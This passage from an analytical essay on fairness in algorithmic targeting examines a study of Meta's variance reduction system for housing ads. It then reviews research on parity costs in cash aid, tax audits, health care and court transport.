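These figures depend on an estimated baseline, since Meta doesn't tell advertisers the one it uses. The researchers used the average mix of impressions across all their VRS advertisements, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This method is partly circular, because if VRS had always given Black users five points too few impressions, the estimated baseline would also have been five points too low and would have hidden the error. But a large hidden error is unlikely, because the estimate is close to the make-up of the audiences Meta matched to the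 lists, which were about 43% Black and 45% male.

Declaring an advertisement as housing also affects more than whether VRS applies. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company looks for inputs that may identify protected traits and removes them from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit advertisements. Removing them could reduce a skew even if VRS had no effect.

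A smaller test helps separate the two effects. The researchers ran the hair-product advertisement on three audiences and also declared it as an employment ad and as a credit ad, the categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended VRS.

| Declared as | Black users' share of impressions | Gap from the 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% to 65% | 18 to 23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% | 13 to 18 points |
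| Housing | 43% to 44% | 1 to 2 points |

If Meta removes the same inputs in all three categories, removing them accounts for only about five points of the correction. In that case, VRS must have produced most of the correction for the copies declared as housing.

The test also suggests that the voluntary version of VRS was weak. The employment and credit copies stayed above the 10% threshold and were more similar to the undeclared copies than to the housing copies. Imana and colleagues infer that Meta tolerates larger gaps where no court has set a target. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single advertisement unrelated to jobs or credit. The credit result is also out of date, because Meta replaced that category in January 2025 with one for financial products and services (*2025 Out-of-cycle changes*).

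### Fewer people for the same money

On average across the 36 pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. An advertisement that reached 1,000 people for $20 without VRS would reach about 900 with it.

Meta had written that the multipliers VRS adjusts "do not necessarily change" what advertisers pay, because the price of an impression depends on the competing advertisements. That can be true of a single auction but misleading about a whole campaign. Suppose an advertiser bids 10, and the winner of each auction pays just enough to beat the next-highest bid. If VRS raises the bid to 13, the price stays the same in every auction the advertiser would have won anyway. But the advertiser now also wins auctions in which the strongest rival bid between 10 and 13, and each of those costs more than 10. The average price goes up, and the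 budget runs out after fewer impressions.

The 12% figure probably overstates the cost for a typical housing advertiser. Every advertisement in the race tests exceeded the 10% threshold without VRS, but the rough estimate in the previous section suggests only about a third of real housing advertisements would. An advertisement already close to its baseline needs fewer of the expensive additional impressions.

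The effect of the small budgets is less clear. In Meta's example, VRS adjusts after every 15 impressions, so an advertisement with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 adjustments and one with 150 allows only 10. At that rate, the test advertisements would have had about 100. In a longer campaign, VRS might reach the under-served group at lower cost, or it might correct the audience more fully and cost more.

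Some of the increase may not come from VRS. Meta's models could be worse at finding responsive users without the inputs Meta removes, which would raise costs for any advertisement declared as housing. The employment and credit copies could have tested this, but the researchers report only the racial mix of those copies' audiences. The two copies in each pair also faced different competition, because they went to different people. Such differences should partly cancel out over 36 pairs, but the published averages have no confidence intervals.

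### Levelling down in live auctions

The researchers looked more closely at the six pairs that used the hair-product advertisement, three of which measured race and three gender. In four of the six, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, the ad reached far fewer people in one racial group, with no matching gain in the other. The first published version of the study miscalculated the figures for men in these pairs. These results come from the corrected version, and the researchers say the correction doesn't change their conclusions.

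All three gender pairs were among the four in which both groups lost, but they are weaker evidence of levelling down than they seem. VRS corrects race and gender together, so it was probably also moving impressions from Black users to White users. Suppose the advertisement reached 450 men and 550 women without VRS, and 400 men and 450 women with it, so that both groups lost. The number of White people reached could still have risen from 400 to 480, and a test that counts only men and women would miss this gain.

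The race pairs are the better test for this advertisement, and both races lost exposure in only one of the three. Levelling down can therefore happen in live auctions, as the simulations described earlier predicted, but these pairs are too few to show how often. The average fall in reach is firmer evidence that VRS gave users less exposure overall.

### Gaps in the settlement terms

Meta could have met every target in the settlement while advertisements reached far fewer people. Suppose a housing advertisement gets 600 impressions from Black users and 400 from White users, and its baseline is 42% Black. The variance is 18%. Meta could bring it to zero by cutting Black users' impressions to 290 and leaving White users' at 400. The advertisement would lose almost a third of its impressions without reaching any more White users.

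Imana and colleagues recommend that future rules address this risk, for example by requiring that total impressions not fall. Whether such a rule is needed may depend on how a platform makes the correction. Timmaraju and colleagues found that VRS corrected more advertisements when it could lower bids as well as raise them. Lowering a bid takes an impression away from one person without giving it to another. The advertiser keeps the money and can spend it elsewhere, but the next impression may well cost more.

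A second gap is that the settlement counts impressions, not people, so the earlier example of 100 men and one woman would satisfy it. Meta's training of VRS did not discourage showing the ad repeatedly to the same woman, because that earned as many points as showing it to a new one. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance in reach. Meta already reports reach to advertisers by gender, so the change should be feasible, at least for gender.

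The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. On the strictest reading of the final targets, 19% of the larger housing advertisements could miss the 10% threshold for race, and Meta was free to choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers collected about 33,000 American political advertisements from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, and compared the effect of leaving out the largest with that of leaving out a random selection.

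| Advertisements allowed to miss the threshold | Impressions left out if they are the largest | Impressions left out if they are random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% threshold) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (race, 5% threshold) | 90.3% | 39% |

A platform could therefore report 81% coverage while correcting ads with only 21% of impressions. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do.

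There is no evidence that Meta left out large campaigns, and there is some reason to doubt it. Meta expected VRS to work better on large campaigns because they allow more rounds of adjustment. Consistent with this, 85.5% of advertisements with over 1,000 impressions met the 10% threshold for race in the summer of 2024, compared with 83.8% of all those with at least 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still very small, and these figures don't show how campaigns with a million fared. Guidehouse could have answered the question from the totals it already had by calculating the share of impressions, not just of advertisements, that met each threshold. Imana and colleagues recommend such a check, along with separate targets for advertisements of different sizes.

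Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, turns the criticisms into minimum standards for future rules. The standards draw on the same study, and two of its researchers gave feedback on them, so they are not independent support for it. One standard is that a platform's goal should not depend on how it delivered advertisements in the past. The settlement's baseline depends on past delivery because it gives more weight to users who recently saw more advertisements. If Meta's system showed women fewer advertisements of every kind, women would make up less of the baseline, and VRS would aim to show them fewer housing advertisements too.

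### Splitting the budget

In a second experiment, Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler correction. They split $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using VRS. They again made 36 comparisons with the same six advertisements. In the vast majority, the split campaigns together reached more Black users, more White users, more men and more women than VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

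The result is strong evidence that VRS was not the most efficient way to bring in a mixed audience, so at least some of the 12% increase in cost seems to come from Meta's method rather than from parity itself. How much is uncertain, because the two methods differ in more than efficiency.

Splitting the budget equally between Black and White users targets a different mix of impressions from the one VRS targets. If impressions cost the same for both groups, the split campaigns give Black users 50% of them. Against a baseline of 42%, that is a variance of 8%, which meets the settlement's 10% threshold but not its 5% one. If impressions to Black users were 10% cheaper, their share would rise to 52.6%, and the variance would exceed both thresholds. To match the baseline at equal prices, the researchers would have had to spend $8.40 on Black users and $11.60 on White users. They acknowledge that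 equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and they report the reach and cost of the split campaigns but not their variance. VRS may therefore have come closer to its own target in some of the comparisons where the split campaigns did better.

The split campaigns also used better data. The researchers knew each voter's race and gender from public records and could target each group directly, whereas VRS has to estimate from behaviour which users will improve the mix. Some of the split campaigns' advantage must come from this better data. An ordinary advertiser, or Meta itself, would have less accurate data and would probably gain less.

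Measuring by reach may also have made the split campaigns look better. Meta optimized for clicks in both experiments, so even its normal delivery did not aim to maximize reach. Dividing the budget could have pushed the system to spread its impressions over more people, some of whom were less likely to click. An advertiser who cares about clicks or applications would want to see those figures too. Gelauff and colleagues found in Greensboro that dividing one audience into four raised the cost per click. Their result doesn't contradict this one, because they compared the divided campaign with an ordinary campaign, not with VRS.

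For the same reason, the second experiment cannot show that parity is possible without losing overall effectiveness. Showing that would require comparing split campaigns with ordinary, uncorrected delivery, and the researchers don't report such a comparison.

### Could Meta split budgets itself?

Most housing advertisers could not copy the experiment. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for developers, the platform resets the gender setting to "all genders" for advertisements in its restricted categories, and few landlords know the race of the people they want to reach. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget for advertisers. Meta already infers race to run VRS and sells tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically.

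Meta had objected to this approach two years earlier, writing that the proposal by Gelauff and colleagues to divide campaigns by group might not be workable where rules forbid the direct use of demographic traits. Unlike VRS, a system that divided budgets would have to sort people into groups before showing them any ads. That is a real legal and privacy obstacle, but VRS already relies on behavioural proxies for race, so the difference may be one of degree.

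BISG's errors would also send much of the money meant for Black users to others. Meta would need eight campaigns to cover each combination of the settlement's four racial groups and two genders, so a $20 budget would leave $2.50 for each campaign.

Meta could instead keep VRS and pay part of the cost. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction sets prices for these advertisements, so that advertisers don't bear the whole cost of the impressions VRS adds. This would shift some of the loss to Meta without making the correction more efficient. It could still help users, because an advertiser who pays less per impression can reach more people with the same budget. It would also give Meta a reason to look for a cheaper method. Meta has no such reason while advertisers pay and cannot see what VRS adds to their bills.

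Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. The page where Austin announced VRS was last updated in December 2023, well before the study came out. Nobody appears to have published another independent test of VRS, even though the method needs no special access and the 36 pairs in the first experiment cost at most $1,440. Running only the hair-product advertisement on three audiences, with and without the housing label, would cost $120. The undeclared copies were so heavily skewed that even this small test could give a good indication of whether Meta has kept VRS running for housing since the settlement ended in June 2026.

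## Studies of public programmes: cash aid, tax audits, health care and transport

Public agencies use scores to decide whom to help and whom to investigate. How much effectiveness they lose by requiring parity depends largely on whether the score measures the programme's real goal. In several programmes it did not, and changing the score affected disparity and effectiveness much more than a parity rule would have.

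### Cash aid and the accuracy of the tool

Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, soon after COVID-19 reached the country. The programme first paid informal workers in and around the capital. The government then extended it to the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative districts. It had enough money to pay 29% of the people who registered there, but no national record of who was poor.

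In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the tool they developed for this expansion. They measured phone users' poverty with a survey, then trained a model to predict it from phone records, including where people made calls and how they used mobile money. The programme paid the subscribers the model ranked poorest.

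They measured effectiveness by *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29% whom a method misses. The rural figures below come from a phone survey of 8,915 people. The national figures come from a simulation of a larger programme, based on a household survey.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
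| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets and family traits | Not measured | 37% |

The phone model was the most accurate method available for the rural programme, though it still missed over half of the poor. The original rule did worse than a lottery, but the government had designed it for people who lost work in lockdowns, not necessarily the poorest. The household index would have done much better nationally, but Togo did not have the data to use it.

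To compare groups, Aiken and colleagues subtract the share of a group who are poor from the share the programme selects:

gap = selection rate − poverty rate = (wrong selections − wrong rejections) ÷ size of the group

They call a gap of zero demographic parity, but it is not the same as equal selection rates. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are poor, a programme that selects 40% of the first and 20% of the second has no gap by this measure. A group can also have no gap when the programme makes many mistakes within it, if wrong selections and wrong rejections are equal in number.

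No method eliminated the gaps, and geographic targeting produced the largest ones. If ethnic groups live in different regions, a rule that accepts or rejects whole districts also accepts or rejects large parts of a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a lender who deliberately creates this problem by judging people only by their neighbourhood, and so refuses creditworthy members of a minority who live in riskier areas. The phone model distinguished between people within a district and did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

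Replacing geographic targeting with the phone model therefore reduced both the errors and the largest gaps between groups. Accuracy clearly improved in the rural programme, but in the national data, which the researchers used to compare groups, the phone model's exclusion error was only two to five points lower. When the model and phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly cancelling the phone model's gain over geographic targeting.

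All these comparisons cover only people with phones. In the household survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. With equal numbers of men and women, a programme that selected the same fraction of male and female phone owners would pay more than twice as many men as women. People could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone, so the real imbalance may have been smaller.

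Registration also excluded many people. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register and 72% of attempts succeeded, so about 29% of voters registered, and even a perfect score could not have helped the rest.

### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used models to help choose whom to audit since the 1970s. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested different models on about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random audits are more representative of taxpayers than ordinary ones, which cover only people the IRS already suspected.

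Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people a year. Parity meant an equal audit rate in each tenth of the income distribution. The researchers measured utility mainly by the unpaid tax the audits found, and counted an error as significant if someone had understated their tax by more than $200.

| What the model predicts | Fairness rule | Revenue | Audits that find a significant error |
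|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | None | $3.05 billion | 96.5% |
| Chance of an error | Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 92.0% |
| Chance of an error | Equal opportunity | $0.69 billion | 87.6% |
| Chance of an error | Audit rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 96.0% |
| Amount owed | None | $10.22 billion | 76.7% |

The parity rule reduced revenue by $0.30 billion, or about 10%. Predicting the amount owed instead of the chance of an error raised revenue by $7.17 billion, about 24 times the loss from the parity rule.

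Which taxpayers a model selects for audit depends heavily on what it is built to predict. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $2,000 and another has a 50% chance of owing an extra $40,000. A model that ranks people by their chance of an error selects the first, for an expected return of $1,900, while a model that predicts the amount owed selects the second, for an expected return of $20,000. In the real data, high earners' errors were larger but harder to predict, and the model that predicted the chance of an error selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes.

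The model that predicted the amount owed did not produce parity either. It selected people for audit more often as income rose, which is close to what a perfectly informed tax authority would do. Misreporting also becomes more common as income rises, so under equal audit rates high earners would be audited less, relative to how often they misreport, than low earners.

The 10% loss is not the cost of exact parity, because audit rates on the final list still differed. The training method had applied the parity rule to the model's predictions before the budget cut them down to a short list. When Black and colleagues controlled the list directly, they required only that the audit rate never fall as income rises. The best list under this rule had the same audit rate in each of the top seven income groups, and revenue fell by less than 2%.

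The researchers estimate that audits chosen by the predicted amount owed would also cost the IRS more, at $500 million compared with $80 million for audits chosen by the chance of an error. The IRS spent about $125 million a year. When the researchers limited each model to that sum and worked down its ranking until the money ran out, the audits chosen by the predicted amount owed found $2.2 billion, and those chosen by the chance of an error found $3.7 billion.

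Choosing people by the return on each dollar of audit cost raised these totals to $21.1 billion and $19.0 billion, but nearly all the audits then fell on people with low incomes. Audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. This difference in cost is partly a policy choice, since the IRS audits many poorer people by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

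The target also affects racial disparity. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. Because the IRS does not record race, they estimated it with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and calculated a range for the disparity to allow for errors. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The 2025 version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives the same range.

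Much of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers paid through the tax system. Among them, the IRS audited Black people at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers make 21% of EITC claims but face 43% of EITC audits. Those shares imply that their audit rate is about 2.8 times that of others, just below the researchers' range.

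In its main programme for auditing EITC claimants, the IRS looks for credits that people should not have received. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate targeting unpaid tax from any source instead, with the same number of EITC audits. The IRS would have found more unpaid tax and audited Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants.

The claimants who owe most often hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify, and they are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants appear more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which leads to larger errors in the credit itself. A parity rule would therefore move audits away from Black claimants under the current target and towards them under the broader one. Each audit would also cost more under the broader target, because business income is harder to check than a claim for a child.

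The choice of target does not account for the whole disparity. Black claimants overclaim credits more often, but the disparity in audits is larger than that difference would explain. Elzayn and colleagues suggest the information available to the IRS may predict errors better for some groups than others, and a different model might narrow the gap without finding many fewer overclaims. This evidence is only suggestive because the IRS keeps the details of its model secret.

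In September 2023, then IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits. This should narrow the overall racial gap in audit rates even if the disparity among EITC claimants stays the same.

### Health care and the wrong measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

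The researchers tested calibration by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The developer had trained the score to predict the cost of care, which understated Black patients' need because they had less access to care, and the health system therefore spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

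Removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. But Black patients made up about 12% of patient records, so at 17.7% they were already overrepresented by the standard of demographic parity. An auditor who checked only selection rates would have concluded that the programme favoured them. A parity rule would have cut their automatic places by a third, even though the score already excluded many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

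According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped relying on cost alone. This assumes, as the hospital's programme does, that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. If some very sick patients gain little from extra care, illness is also an imperfect target, though much closer to the programme's purpose than cost.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a similar problem in their diabetes data. They trained one model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes, and checked it against a measure that also included blood tests given to everyone. The model underestimated risk in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because some of them had less access to doctors. This happened even though the model's inputs included each patient's race.

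Leaving race out of a model can also cause errors, even when the target is good. With the combined measure of diabetes as its target, a model without race failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who would have benefited, and recommended it for about 9% of White patients who would not. Adding race made the model more accurate and corrected these errors in both groups.

### Court transport and the cost of distance

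In the United States, missing a court date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail, so a public defender's office may want to offer clients free rides. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, simulated such a programme using 22,283 cases from the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. They estimated each client's chance of appearing without a ride, assumed that everyone given a ride would appear, and priced rides at $5 a mile.

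To get the most people to court, the office should offer rides to the clients whose chance of appearing rises most per dollar spent. With a budget of about $80,000, this plan spent an average of $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese residents tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides would cost more even with better predictions.

Equal spending would still not provide equal help, because the same money buys fewer long rides than short ones. The simulation of a city described earlier defined parity by the number of rides, and imposing it reduced additional appearances by about 3%.

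Instead of imposing parity, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let officials decide how much a gap matters:

value of a plan = benefit from rides and appearances − λ × total gap in spending

The gap for each group is the difference between spending per client in that group and spending per client overall. The best plan depends only on the benefit if λ is zero, and has equal spending per client in every group if λ is large enough. The problem reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, so a computer can find the best plan quickly.

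The same reasoning applies to shares of rides. Suppose officials in the simulated city would accept one fewer appearance for each percentage point added to Black residents' share of rides, up to 50%. Raising the share from the most efficient level, 30%, to 50% loses 20 appearances, which is the most officials would accept, so there is no net gain. But if the loss grows with the square of the shift, stopping at 40% loses only 5 appearances, and officials would accept losing 10. The best plan is then a 40% share, halfway between the most efficient share and parity.

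The researchers also surveyed 136 Americans. The vast majority would accept fewer appearances to give Black clients more rides, and both Democrats and Republicans on average wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients. In another survey by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, of 144 people, only 19% chose the plan with the most appearances. The samples are small, and the respondents did not have to live with the results, but the answers suggest that many people would accept some loss of effectiveness.

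The Santa Clara simulation probably overstates the benefit of rides, because some people would miss court even with one. Earlier research has found that offering rides without targeting may not improve average attendance. An office could run an experiment to find out whom rides help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate how much data would be enough to find a nearly optimal plan. The amount is the same with or without a preference for equal spending, because the office can calculate spending gaps directly from the plan and the experiment only has to measure the effects of rides.

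### Small losses under a different standard

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied models for programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, each of which could help only a limited number of people. After training the models, they set a separate threshold for each group to make recall, the share of people in need whom the model selected, more equal. This reduced disparities substantially with a negligible loss of accuracy, which they measured as precision, the share of selected people who had the predicted need.

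Equal recall is the same standard as equal opportunity, and it does not require demographic parity. The two are related by

selection rate = base rate × recall ÷ precision

Suppose recall is 40% and precision is 50% in both groups. If the base rates are 30% and 15%, the programme selects 24% of one group and 12% of the other, so it can equalise recall while selecting a larger share of the group with greater need. Demographic parity would require equal selection rates despite that difference, which forces additional errors, as Zhao and Gordon's bound shows. The finding is therefore good evidence that some kinds of fairness can be achieved in practice with little loss of effectiveness, but not that demographic parity can.

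When Black and colleagues tested equal opportunity on tax audits, revenue fell by 77%. They changed the model's training, while Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted the final list of people, which is probably a more reliable way to keep the best candidates in each group.

The two studies also measured effectiveness differently. In the tax study, precision, the share of audits that found an error, fell from 96.5% to 87.6%. Revenue fell much further because some errors are worth far more than others. The model that predicted the amount owed found the most money but had the lowest precision, at 76.7%. Precision is a good guide to effectiveness only when correct selections have roughly equal value.

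### Choosing the fairest plan without waste

To prevent levelling down, Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, consider only plans that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan would help one group more without helping the other less. They then choose the fairest of these.

The method starts with an experiment or similar data that shows how much different people benefit from a programme. It then finds the plans that maximise

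α × average benefit in group A + (1 − α) × average benefit in group B

for every α between 0 and 1. When α is high, the best plan favours group A, and when it is low, the best plan favours group B. Together, these plans make up the Pareto optimal set. The method picks the one with the smallest gap, by whatever measure of unfairness the officials have chosen. The officials never have to set α themselves, which would mean defending in public a decision about how much each group counts.

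Suppose a programme has 800 places for 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. A place helps 20% of recipients in group A and 30% in group B, and nobody can predict which recipients it will help.

| Plan | Places for A | Places for B | People helped in A | People helped in B | Total helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No places for anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers helped | 480 | 320 | 96 | 96 | 192 |
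| Demographic parity | 400 | 400 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Most people helped | 0 | 800 | 0 | 240 | 240 |

The first plan treats the groups equally, but the method rules it out because filling the empty places would help people in both groups. The other three are all Pareto optimal. If officials measure unfairness by the number of people helped, the method picks the second plan, and if they measure it by selection rates, it picks the third. Both help fewer people in total than the last plan, so the method prevents waste, but fairness still reduces overall effectiveness.

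The method also does not guarantee parity. In the diabetes example, a single risk threshold is best for every group at once, so it is the only Pareto optimal plan, and choosing it would leave screening rates unequal. If the law bars officials from using group membership, they can compare only plans that ignore it.

Viviano and Bradic apply the method to student awards. They also prove that the extra unfairness from using a limited sample shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. This could seriously limit a small programme.

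### Why the costs differ

The table compares the cases by what caused the disparity and what happened when researchers changed the selection method in a simulation.

| Case | Main source of the disparity | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Geographic tool too coarse | Use phone records | Fewer poor people missed |
| Audits by income | Target ignored the amount owed | Predict the amount | Over three times the revenue, at six times the audit cost |
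| Audits by race | Target covered only credits | Look for all unpaid tax | More unpaid tax found, at a higher cost per audit |
| Additional health care | Cost stood in for illness | Select by illness | More places for sicker Black patients |
| Court transport | Longer rides cost more | Equalise rides | 3% fewer additional appearances |
| Diabetes screening | Base rates differed | Equalise screening rates | Worse decisions for some Asian and White patients |

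In the first four cases, the agency could reduce the disparity it was worried about and also come closer to its own goal, though better audits needed more money. Only the last two changes imposed parity, and both made the programme less effective, because of distance in court transport and real differences in risk in diabetes screening.

Correcting a target does not usually produce parity, and it can increase the effectiveness lost by imposing parity. Under the original health-care score, a parity rule would have moved about 6% of the automatic places from Black patients to White patients. If the hospital had selected patients by illness, the same rule would have moved about 35% of the places, nearly all of them from sicker patients to healthier ones. The biased score therefore made the loss from parity look much smaller than it was. In the training scheme, faulty records made the loss look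 too large. An agency has to check its target before it can estimate this loss.
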